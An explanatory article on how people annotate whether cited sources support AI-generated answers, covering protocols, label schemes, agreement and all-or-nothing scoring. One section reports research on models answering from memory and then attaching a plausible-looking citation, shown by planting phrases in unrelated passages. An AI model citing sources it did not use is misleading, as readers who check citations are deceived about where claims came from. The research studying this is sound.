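# Human annotation of faithfulness in generated answers: all-or-nothing scoring, annotator agreement and the reliability of expert verification

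## What annotators of faithfulness are asked to judge

Many AI systems that answer questions now cite their sources, usually with links or numbered markers that point to a document for each sentence. The citations let a reader check the answer, but they help only if the documents contain what the answer attributes to them. To measure how often they do, researchers use faithfulness annotation, in which people read answers alongside their sources and judge whether the sources support each claim.

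*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) includes an example of a three-sentence answer to a question about what the James Webb Space Telescope had recently discovered. The first sentence describes the dust clouds that the telescope can look into and has no citation. The second credits Webb with "the first direct image of an exoplanet" and a picture of the Pillars of Creation, and cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The third is about plans to study the next object that arrives from interstellar space, and cites another NASA page.

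The first sentence fails because it has no source. Its content is familiar, but Liu and colleagues wanted a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic". For the second sentence, a checker opens both links. The NASA page reports that researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet, not that Webb took the first picture of one, so it gives no support. The CNN page supports only the part about the Pillars of Creation, so its support is partial. The sentence fails because the two pages together still don't support the claim about the exoplanet picture. The third sentence passes, so one sentence in three has full support.

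The answer is the whole text the system returns. Annotators give a verdict on each claim in it. Here a claim is a sentence, but in other studies it is a smaller statement taken from a sentence. The cited evidence is the passage or document the answer cites for a claim. A claim is supported, or faithful, if this evidence backs everything in it.

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component looks through a collection of documents, often split into short passages, and selects the few that best match the question. A language model then receives the question and those passages, writes an answer from them, and cites a passage for each statement. The design does not force the model to use only those passages, so it can write a sentence from facts it learned in training and still cite a passage for it. Some systems write the answer first and search for matching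 sources afterwards.

A citation can also fail because the cited document does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate fault from lack of support.

### Support, truth and use

One can ask whether the source supports a cited sentence, whether the sentence is true, and whether the system actually took it from that source. These questions are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, separate them using the example "What is the capital of Germany?". The first four rows below follow their cases. The last row applies their remark that an answer can cite a document properly and still be wrong because the document is wrong.

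| Answer | Cited document | Backed? | True? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Gives Berlin as the capital; the system took the answer from it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | Gives Berlin as the capital; the system answered from memory and added the citation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Berlin | Mentions only that Bonn is no longer the capital; the system relied on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | Praises Berlin's nightlife; the system matched the word "Berlin" | No | Yes | No |
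| Bonn | An outdated page that gives Bonn as the capital; the system took the answer from it | Yes | No | Yes |

The gap between support and truth can be large. The clearest numbers come from summarisation, where annotators make the same judgement with the article as the cited source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles in two rounds. The annotators first compared each summary with its article alone, then looked for evidence anywhere, including Wikipedia and Google, for the machine-written summaries that had failed. One summary correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Only 23.1% of the summaries written by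 the BBC's own journalists were faithful, because journalists add background that the rest of the article lacks. The researchers presumed these summaries true and left them out of the second round.

So a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" doesn't establish whether a claim is true or false. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the summaries that Google places above its search results, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found a claim that Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. One cited source gave 2023 and another 2024. An answer that gave either date and cited only the source for that date would be fully supported, but the annotator still wouldn't know which year was right.

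Annotators usually judge whether a document supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, because judging support requires only the claim and the document. Judging truth may require evidence from anywhere, and Liu and colleagues thought it hard to do for all but the simplest claims. Where truth itself matters, it has to be judged separately. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, an auditing agent records both whether the material the system gathered supports each claim and whether the claim is factually right.

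Wallat and colleagues focused on the third question, whether the system used the document it cites. They call support "correctness" and call a citation "faithful" only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the claim, and causally influenced it. Most annotation studies use "faithfulness" to mean support, and the word has that meaning here. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models often answer from memory and then pick a passage that looks suitable, which they call post-rationalization.

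To test this, they had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from Google users with five retrieved passages. They then copied a short phrase from the answer into a passage that did not support it and ran the question again. For example, after the model had named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they pasted "Carl Weathers" into a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text too. In reruns where the original phrase came back, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

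These results cover one model, and the test had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control by counting how often a model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. When they loosely counted any citation of such a passage in the new answer, the rate was 79% to 90% with planting and 100% without, so the high rates don't show that planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations on the copied phrase itself, so their 55% need not be an artefact of this kind, but they had no control to show it.

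The effect was weaker but still present for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case it had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After four words of that answer were pasted into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. These rates are probably lower than the earlier 57% partly because Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, while Qwen had to choose exactly one. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check flagged cases by hand to see how often this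 happened.

Human annotators cannot tell by reading how often a model used the passage, because a supported answer looks the same whether it did or not. Measuring this requires an experiment on the system or an examination of its internal workings like the one attempted in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026).

### Where the practice came from

Earlier studies that checked summaries, such as the one by Maynez and colleagues, each used their own procedure. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) objected to this variety and proposed a common standard, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), with a two-step protocol for annotators. Under AIS, a sentence passes if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to" and the source's name added at the start. For example, a system might write that George Harrison was 25 when his album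 *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cite a passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date. The sentence passes because the reader can work out his age, even though the passage never states it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not ask annotators to judge whether a sentence is true. They took the source as given and left its quality to other measures.

Liu and colleagues applied this test to commercial products. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four answer engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had 34 crowd workers judge the results. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 68.7% for perplexity.ai to 11.1% for YouChat, which often cited nothing. The same workers rated the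 answers about 4.5 out of 5 for both fluency and usefulness, so a reader would not notice the missing support from the prose.

Those products are long out of date. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages, mostly because the pages did not address the claim. This figure and the earlier one do not establish a trend, because Xu and colleagues counted small claims instead of sentences, accepted loosely supported claims, and used a language model to judge support. Other recent audits are less favorable. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three answer engines. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 models that write research reports, found that links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of its three measures.

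### What 64 human evaluations reported

Not all researchers adopted the common standard. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, searched 12,418 papers published at the main language-technology venues between 2019 and 2024 and found 61 in which people had checked generated text for hallucination, the usual term for content without a basis. Of the 64 evaluations in those papers, 31 dealt with summaries and only six with question answering, so the survey describes practice in the wider field more than how people evaluate cited answers.

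Definitions differed in what annotators compared the text with, whether a claim that went beyond the source without contradicting it counted as an error, and how many kinds of error they distinguished. Most evaluations used the source text as the standard. Seven used outside knowledge, and the surveyors could not tell what 11 others used. Some definitions were more careful than others. One study of medical texts had annotators look for errors that could harm a patient's treatment after discharge, while another study gave its annotators little more than "no stuff that is not factual". Two teams using such different definitions could report different hallucination rates for the same text without either making a mistake.

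The surveyors also noted which details of method each evaluation left out:

| Detail | Evaluations without it (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Quality checks, such as training or a pilot | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
| Interface the annotators used | 34 |
| Measure of agreement between annotators | 20 |
| Annotators' special skills | 19 |
| Guidelines | 18 |
| Who the annotators were | 14 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |
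| Definition of hallucination | 5 |
| Type of annotation | 2 |

Only eight evaluations gave all ten. Reporting of agreement is somewhat worse than the table suggests, since 27 evaluations gave no agreement result, whether or not they named a measure. Researchers may have carried out a step that their paper omits, but the omission leaves readers unable to tell a careful study from a careless one. The survey has a similar weakness, since its team did not test agreement on their own annotations. One author read each paper, although two authors later reviewed all the annotations.

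### Human verdicts as the reference

These gaps matter beyond the studies themselves because automatic checkers are also evaluated against human verdicts. Xu and colleagues had 98,020 claims to check, too many to read by hand, so they used an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to return the verdict a person would give. Two people then labeled 100 of the same claims afresh and settled their disagreements, and the judge matched their final labels on 98. Confidence in the 11.0% figure rests largely on that sample.

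In a comparison like this, the human verdict counts as correct by definition. If annotators pass a claim that the source does not support, a checker that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that catches it.

Annotators can also judge only the assertions they are given. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that writes legal answers and audits its own citations, two people with legal training labelled 148 assertions without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool had flagged 87.5% of the assertions that they thought needed attention, and they agreed with 80.2% of its flags. But the tool had also split the answers into assertions, and the annotators never saw anything it dropped in the process, so 87.5% is an upper limit in that respect. Splitting can lose a considerable number of facts. Xu and colleagues checked their own splitting step on 100 overviews and found that it had missed 273.

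Human judgments can also determine how whole methods are rated. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, describes a 2026 competition in which automatic judges ranked a set of RAG systems. The organisers scored each judge by how closely its ranking matched one derived from human assessments. The winning entry, from Tran and colleagues, did little more than check whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it. The team points out that the reference ranking came from a single set of human assessments, and that they cannot tell whether the same methods would do well against another.

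## Judging one claim against its cited source

In each of those human assessments, an annotator judges one piece of text against one source. The annotator chooses a unit to judge, works out what it means, finds the relevant part of the source, compares the two element by element, and picks a label. Guidelines differ on each of these steps, so two careful annotators following different guidelines can label the same sentence differently.

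An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose someone asks an AI system about tamorvil, an imaginary blood pressure drug, and the answer contains this sentence:

> In a trial of 412 adults, tamorvil lowered systolic blood pressure by about 12 mmHg and caused no serious side effects.

The sentence cites the trial's abstract, which reports that 412 adults took either tamorvil or a placebo for eight weeks and that systolic pressure fell by 11.8 mmHg more in the tamorvil group. The abstract doesn't mention side effects. It therefore supports two of the sentence's three factual elements, the size of the trial and the drop in pressure, but not the absence of serious side effects.

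### Choosing the unit

Most protocols use the sentence as the unit of judgment because software can easily find sentence boundaries. For example, the RAG track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) requires research groups to submit answers already split into sentences. TREC is a yearly event where groups enter their systems in a common test and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judge the output.

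Even judging one claim against its cited source can go wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from an answer about Taylor Swift in which a single unit contains two sentences. The first blames the age gap for Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal, and the second describes her relationships with men closer to her age, such as Joe Jonas, as easier. The cited article is about Gyllenhaal, and the lines the paper reproduces from it don't mention Jonas. The human assessor labelled the unit as fully supported. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used as the LLM judge, labelled it as partially supported, which looks right based on those lines.

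The alternative is to split each sentence into smaller statements with one fact apiece. The tamorvil sentence would become three claims, two of them supported, and the verdicts would show which one is not. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, in which an answer says that a hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch can identify and direct network traffic. The cited passage supports the half about hubs, but none of the retrieved passages supports the half about switches, and a single verdict on the sentence cannot show that difference.

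Splitting sentences into smaller claims adds work for annotators, though. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) considered using smaller claims in *EXPERTQA*, a study in which specialists judged answers to their own questions, but kept to sentences because of the expense. Their answers averaged 5.8 sentences. If each sentence held three facts, as the tamorvil sentence does, an annotator would have to give about 17 verdicts per answer instead of about six.

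A careless split also changes what the answer claims. Someone might turn the last part of the tamorvil sentence into "Tamorvil causes no serious side effects", when the answer claimed only that none occurred among the people in one trial. If the abstract reported no serious side effects in that trial, the original sentence would pass, but the split claim should fail, because an eight-week trial of 412 people can't establish that the drug causes none.

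Dropping a qualifier can also hide an error. Suppose the system had written that pressure fell by about 12 mmHg "within a week", when the abstract gives only the result after eight weeks. If the split drops "within a week", the abstract supports the remaining claim and annotators never see the error. Poor splitting can therefore raise or lower scores.

Two parts of a summary can each match the article but, when combined, give events in the wrong order or make a pronoun refer to the wrong person. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries for this reason.

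Splitting a sentence into small statements can also drop facts, as it did with Google's AI Overviews. Counting the missing facts doesn't reveal altered claims. To find those, someone has to compare each statement with the sentence it came from, so it makes sense to keep the full sentence on the annotator's screen.

### Reading the claim before the source

Sentences in an answer often depend on the question or on earlier sentences for their meaning. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a track in which one test sentence reads "melatonin and dehydroepiandrosterone (DHEA) might help as well". An annotator can't check that without knowing what they might help with. The question was how to lower one's cortisol level, so the annotator can restate the sentence as a claim that melatonin and DHEA might help to lower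 cortisol.

Rashkin and colleagues call such a restatement an explicature. It is a paraphrase that is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, but that a reader can understand without the surrounding conversation. Annotators judge the meaning of the explicature. They don't have to write it down, but they must be able to form it, and in the first step of the two-step protocol they report whether they can.

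In the first step, the annotator sees the question, any earlier conversation and the answer, but not the source, and judges whether all the information in the answer is interpretable. One system was asked when it last snowed in England on Christmas Day and replied "it was in 2009, but it was white". Under the guidelines, this answer is unclear because "it" could mean several things and the "but" makes no sense, so the annotator does not go on to the next step.

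Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because readers normally assume that a writer meant something sensible, and if they can see the source, they use it to fill any gaps without noticing. They found that hiding the source was crucial to keeping annotators strict.

In the second step, the annotator sees the source and says whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. The guidelines recommend the "according to" test described earlier. A partly supported answer gets a "no". Relevance is not judged in this step, so a fully supported answer can pass even if it doesn't answer the question.

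The second question covers only answers that passed the first, so a high score on it doesn't mean that most answers passed both. On one set of conversational questions, annotators could interpret 43.0% of the answers from a small language model that had no training for the task. The sources supported 82.6% of those, so only about 36% of all the answers passed both steps.

Annotators can also flag an item instead of judging it, for example if the text is corrupted or the source requires expert knowledge. The guidelines' example of such a source is a table of enzymes from the Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions in cell metabolism. Flagging is sensible for annotators without specialist training, but it removes some of the items that call for an expert.

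The last step is to combine several annotators' answers into one label. Rashkin and colleagues used five annotators per item and took the majority. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, asked three raters the same two questions and stated their rule for combining the answers. They dropped an item if two or more raters flagged it, and otherwise counted it as attributable only if at least two raters answered "yes" on support. With three votes this is an ordinary majority, but if one rater flags the item and the other two disagree about support, it counts as not attributable.

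### Finding the evidence and comparing it

The difficulty of the search depends on what counts as the source. In the TREC RAG track, the sources are passages that are typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. BioGen's sources are abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so a fact that appears only in the full article can't support a claim. If the tamorvil paper discussed side effects in its results section but not in its abstract, a BioGen assessor would have to treat the element about side effects as unsupported.

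ExpertQA's annotators sometimes had to open whole web pages. Malaviya and colleagues told them to skim, search for keywords, and not follow links to the rest of the site. This keeps the work manageable, but a keyword search misses passages that use different terms. For example, a search for "side effects" on a medical page will miss a paragraph on "adverse events".

Short passages have the opposite problem, because they can leave out the name of the thing they describe. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines, the question is where the Hero golf challenge takes place, and the passage gives the location of "the event" without naming it. Annotators should flag this, which removes the answer from the data. Much the same gap counted against the system when an answer described an award that Ann Veneman received and the passage referred only to "she" and "Veneman". Three of five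 annotators judged that answer unsupported because they couldn't be sure that it was the same person.

Once the annotator has found the right lines, every element needs checking, including those that look minor. Rashkin and colleagues give these examples:

- An answer dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", and the source has only 1904. It fails.
- An answer lists six basketball players who each won the All-Star MVP award four times. According to the source, two of them did and the other four won it three times. It fails.
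- An answer about the expansion of Versailles correctly names Louis XIV and adds that he was "a very good person". It fails because of the added opinion.

An answer also fails if its facts are right but its wording is misleading or it leaves out important context. These faults are harder to check than a date. The guidelines use a test from the ethics handbook of NPR, the US public radio network, which is whether the person who wrote the source would agree with the answer's interpretation of it.

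### Choosing a label

A yes/no verdict is quick, but the tamorvil sentence gets the same label as one with no basis at all. The TREC RAG tracks of 2024 and 2025 used three labels, full, partial and no support, as in the Webb telescope example. "No support" applies only when the passage is "completely irrelevant" and backs no part of the sentence.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the labels with a passage on college scholarships, racial integration and business in sport. A sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship gets no support. Partial support goes to a sentence that mentions Jackie Robinson, who is in the passage, but adds that such events still resonate and that racial inequality is still a concern. The sentence with full support is the vaguest of the three, stating only that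 sport's impact on society has many facets, including pay, inclusion, culture and business. A system could raise its support score by writing more sentences like it.

The definition of no support, "completely irrelevant", leaves out passages that are on topic but support nothing in the sentence, and passages that contradict it. No other label fits these passages better.

In 2025, BioGen's experts labelled 244 abstracts as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant, in a task where systems had to find further evidence for and against given sentences. Gupta and colleagues don't define the labels, but they count neutral documents as relevant when they score retrieval, so "neutral" presumably means that the abstract is on topic without settling the claim.

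The separate label for contradiction matters in medicine. In the track's other task, systems wrote cited answers to health questions, and experts found that 1.1% to 6.5% of citations contradicted the sentence they were attached to, depending on the system. Assessors could not have recorded these contradictions with the RAG track's three labels.

The table applies the three schemes to the tamorvil sentence, with different versions of the cited abstract.

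| Content of the cited abstract | Yes/no | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial size, drop in pressure, and no serious side effects | Yes | Full | Supporting |
| Trial size and drop in pressure; nothing on side effects | No | Partial | Partially supporting |
| Trial size and drop in pressure; two patients had serious reactions to the drug | No | Partial | Contradicting or partially supporting |
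| The chemistry of tamorvil; no trial | No | None | Neutral |
| A study of knee surgery | No | None | Irrelevant |

The case with the serious reactions matters most to a patient, and only the five-label scheme can distinguish it from a gap in the evidence. Even with that scheme, the annotator has to choose between labels, because the abstract supports two elements of the sentence and contradicts the third. BioGen's overview has no rule for this. Annotators could always give contradiction precedence, or they could split the sentence and label each element separately.

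Partial support also creates work later on, since someone has to decide how much it is worth in the score for the whole answer.

### Rules for hard cases

In the TREC RAG tracks, a sentence without a citation automatically counts as having no support. This rule is simple, but it penalises "Here are the main points" as heavily as an uncited statistic. Malaviya and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label, "missing", and also asked the experts whether each claim needed a citation. The experts thought that about 17% to 22% of claims did not. Systems that searched before writing an answer left 18% of the claims that did need a citation without one.

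**Claims that need more than one citation.** Suppose the tamorvil sentence cites both the abstract and a safety report that lists no serious side effects among the 412 participants. The two documents support the whole sentence only when read together. ExpertQA's annotators judged all the cited documents as a group, so they would mark the support as complete. Rashkin and colleagues' definition also allows a set of sources. The TREC assessors looked only at the first citation, so they would choose partial support even though the system had cited everything it needed.

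TREC adopted its rule for budget reasons. In 2024, systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the organisers chose to cover more questions rather than check every citation. As a result, TREC's labels can understate support for sentences that combine sources. Such sentences are presumably more common in good answers to complicated questions.

**Common knowledge.** Malaviya and colleagues let annotators assume "certain common sense facts" that the evidence didn't state. Rashkin and colleagues asked for a strict reading without further assumptions, but conceded that annotators inevitably use what they know. In their example, a claim says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the source lists the running times of three films. The times add up to 558 minutes, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are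 for the cinema versions.

In one case reported by Muller and colleagues, a system was asked how many countries there are in the United States. It answered "50" and cited a passage that describes the US as a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted this, while Telugu-speaking raters, who saw it in translation, did not. Muller and colleagues suspect that people familiar with the US read the question more loosely.

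Expert annotators may use their background knowledge to find support for a claim where lay readers would find none. If an abstract calls a drug an ACE inhibitor, a cardiologist may feel that it supports the claim that the drug can cause a dry cough, a known side effect of ACE inhibitors. A lay reader would find no mention of a cough. Guidelines for experts should state whether textbook knowledge may fill a gap in the source, since telling them to use "common sense" doesn't answer that question.

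The TREC definitions don't mention rounding, so assessors have to decide how to treat it. The "according to" test helps. It is accurate to write that, according to the abstract, pressure fell by about 12 mmHg, since the figure was 11.8, but not that it fell by more than 12. As in the "late 1904" example, a claim can be less precise than its source but not more. However, leaving out a detail can make a claim too broad. If the trial had included only people with severe hypertension, the source wouldn't support a sentence about "adults".

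**A conclusion that the source implies.** Rashkin and colleagues accept a claim if a reader can directly infer all of it from the source, as with George Harrison's age when his album came out. Inferences that need only arithmetic or dates usually qualify. "Tamorvil is safe" does not follow from an eight-week trial without serious side effects, because the reader must also assume that the drug is safe for longer use and for other patients. Many cases fall between these two, and annotators have to use judgement on them whatever guideline they follow.

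### Asking the people who wrote the questions

The protocols of Rashkin and colleagues and Muller and colleagues rely on trained annotators with no particular stake in the question. For ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues instead recruited 484 people from 32 fields, each with formal education and at least three years of work in their field. The participants wrote questions they had met in their jobs or were curious about, such as why gallic acid has an affinity with trivalent iron ions. Microsoft's Bing Chat and five systems built on GPT-4 supplied the answers, and the researchers sent each question back to the person who wrote it, with an answer attached. Of those who wrote questions, 92% judged at least one answer to a question of their own.

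The expert first rated the whole answer for usefulness and then went through it sentence by sentence. For each sentence, the expert chose one of five labels for support: complete, partial, incomplete, missing if there was no citation, or "N/A" if the link was dead. The expert also judged whether the sentence was relevant and correct, whether its source was reliable and whether it needed a citation. Finally, the expert rewrote the sentence so that it was correct and its references supported it.

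One rule worth copying required an expert who chose "partial" to quote the phrase that lacked support and give the reason. For the tamorvil sentence, the expert would quote "no serious side effects" and note that the abstract doesn't cover them. The annotator has to find the fault before choosing the label, and another person can check the result in seconds. The rule also provides much of what splitting would have provided, with less work.

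The specialists found that around 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked complete support, and that about 51% of the medical claims cited sources they didn't consider fully reliable.

People who write their own questions know what they meant, and in a technical field they can follow the source. But an expert who knows that a claim is true may be tempted to mark it as supported even if the source doesn't prove it. Asking about support and correctness separately should help, since the expert can then record that the claim is true without marking it as supported. It's unclear from this design whether that helps enough, because each question has only one author and nobody else can judge the answer from the same position.

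### Rating more than support

Xu, Qi and colleagues object to judging a citation only by whether the source supports the claim. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law explains inertia and cites a passage from a science fiction film script. The passage supports the sentence, so the citation passes under a yes/no scheme. But the system had also retrieved a physics textbook, which most readers would prefer as the source.

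Their annotators therefore read everything the system had retrieved, ten passages per question, before judging any citation. They then took each sentence through three steps:

1. Decide where the sentence came from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge.
2. If it came from the passages, edit the citations. An annotator can delete one that is misleading, redundant or worse than another available source, and can add one that supplies missing evidence, comes from a better source or lends extra credibility.
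3. Rate the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent) in light of those edits.

In the Newton example, the annotator replaces the film script with the textbook, adds a Wikipedia page, and gives a rating of 4. For the tamorvil sentence, the annotator would add a safety report as missing evidence if the system had retrieved one. If no retrieved passage covered side effects, the annotator could add a citation numbered 0, which stands for the model's own knowledge. Xu, Qi and colleagues argue that such a sentence should never get the top rating, even if its citations are the best available, because the reader can't verify all of it.

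Three people judged each answer independently. A majority vote determined the source of each sentence, and their ratings were averaged. Across 1,200 answers from four models, 62.0% of ratings were 5s and 10.3% were 1s. The most common correction was adding missing evidence.

The first step is also a more careful way to handle sentences without a citation. Annotators left a sentence unrated if it only repeated the question or drew a conclusion from earlier sentences, since it then needed no source. They left about 10% of sentences unrated for this reason. In one answer, for example, such a sentence used subtraction to find the calories in an Oreo without its filling.

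How the remaining uncited sentences are scored can change which system ranks first. Xu, Qi and colleagues ran an automatic version of their rating on 12 models. When sentences that should have had a citation but didn't counted against the score, Llama-3-70b came first with 0.909 out of 1, ahead of GPT-4o with 0.898. When all uncited sentences were ignored, GPT-4o came first with 0.949, ahead of Llama-3-70b with 0.926. The score of LongCite-9B, a model trained to write answers with citations, rose from 0.564 to 0.843.

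The scheme has a serious flaw as a measure of faithfulness. Annotators also leave a sentence unrated when it comes entirely from the model's own knowledge and nothing retrieved supports it, because there was nothing the model could have cited. This unrated category made up 3.1% of sentences, and the guidelines explicitly include "unsupported facts" in it, along with harmless transitions. An entirely invented sentence therefore doesn't affect the average, even though a sentence that mixes a supported fact with an invented one loses points. Anyone who uses the scale to measure faithfulness should count entirely invented sentences separately.

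## All-or-nothing scoring of a whole answer

The same verdicts can give an answer a score of 0 or 0.95 depending on how someone combines them. Let vᵢ be 1 if claim i has full support and 0 if it has partial support or none. For an answer with n claims, the all-or-nothing rule takes the lowest verdict:

strict score = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

A single 0 fails the whole answer, and a system's score is the percentage of its answers that pass. The share of supported claims is the mean of the same verdicts:

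share = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The answer about the Webb telescope had one fully supported sentence out of three, so it fails under the strict rule, and its share of fully supported sentences is 0.33.

The TREC RAG tracks give credit for partial support. Upadhyay and colleagues assign 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. In their example, an answer has three sentences. One passage partially supports the first, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. The answer would fail under the strict rule, but here it gets 1.5 points, for a precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

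Either TREC score can mislead when read alone. If the system deleted the weak citation from the first sentence, precision would rise from 0.75 to 1, even though the answer would have less support. Only the fall in recall to 0.33 would show the loss.

The strict rule has a technical advantage over both alternatives because its result doesn't depend on how finely someone splits the answer. The tamorvil sentence has a share of 0 if it counts as one claim and 0.67 if it counts as three, but it fails the strict rule either way, as long as the split preserves its meaning. Adding ten safe sentences to a bad answer can raise its share, but the answer still fails the strict rule.

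### FACTS Grounding

The best-known benchmark with this rule is FACTS Grounding, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model must answer from that document alone. The answers contain no citations, so the document takes the place of cited evidence. An answer is accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported claim that carries information fails the whole answer.

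LLM judges give the verdicts. In the first version, three models each judged every answer, and a system's score was the average of the three pass rates. The best system scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests and the rule but changed the judges, and the best score was 74.2%. The new judges may be stricter, so the drop doesn't mean that models got worse. The benchmark was still in use in August 2026, when the model report *Thomson* (2026) included it among its tests.

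*MedRiskEval* (2025) took 219 medical requests from FACTS and, instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule, had an LLM judge label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. The share of supported sentences rose by more than 10% for one medical model, while both unsupported sentences and sentences that needed no support became rarer. The rise is hard to interpret because, if sentences that need no support, such as greetings and disclaimers, count in the denominator, a model can raise its share by leaving them out. Leaving them out would make no difference under the all-or-nothing rule.

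### Length and clustered errors

If each claim is supported with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims passes all-or-nothing scoring with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, 77% of answers with 5 claims pass, but only 36% of answers with 20 claims do, although the expected share of supported claims is 95% in both cases. For 90% of the 20-claim answers to pass, p would have to be about 0.995.

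Longer answers may also have a lower p. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, studied this in general fact-checking, using Wikipedia and Google results as evidence instead of cited sources. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and had an automatic checker judge each fact. The checker found support for 94.5% of facts in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. For texts about other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the figure fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

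The strict rule turns these small differences into large differences in the pass rate. If the biographies had one claim for every 20 words, the pass rate would fall from 75% at 100 words to 8% at 500. If p had stayed at 94.5%, the rate at 500 words would be 24%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model runs out of facts it has learned well and turns to less certain ones. This problem may be smaller for a system that is given a good source.

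The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors may cluster in a few answers, for example because the search step found nothing useful for some questions. The table keeps the share of supported claims at 95% and changes only how the errors are distributed across answers.

| Claims per answer | Pass rate, independent errors | Pass rate, half the answers flawless and half with p = 0.90 | Lowest and highest possible pass rate |
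|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 75% to 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 50% to 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 0% to 95% |

The share of answers that pass is lowest when the errors are spread over as many answers as possible, with no more than one in each. If each answer has 20 claims, a 5% error rate is enough to put an error in every answer. The share is highest when all the errors are in 5% of the answers and every claim in those answers is unsupported.

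Zhao and colleagues also measured whether unsupported facts cluster within biographies. A fact was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no such effect between facts further apart. This correlation would raise the pass rate at 20 claims only from 36% to about 40%. However, they measured it relative to each biography's own average, so it leaves out the difference between easy and hard subjects, which is probably the larger source of clustering. A pass rate calculated from the share of supported claims is therefore only a guess, and finding the actual rate requires counting the answers that pass.

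### How annotator errors add up

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the annotator. If an annotator wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer with 20 claims passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such answers fail. With 5 claims, about a tenth fail.

If one of the 20 claims is unsupported, the answer still passes when the annotator misses that claim and flags none of the other 19. The probability of this is 0.30 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 20%. In another 10% of cases, the annotator misses the unsupported claim but wrongly flags a supported one, so the answer fails as it should, but for the wrong reason.

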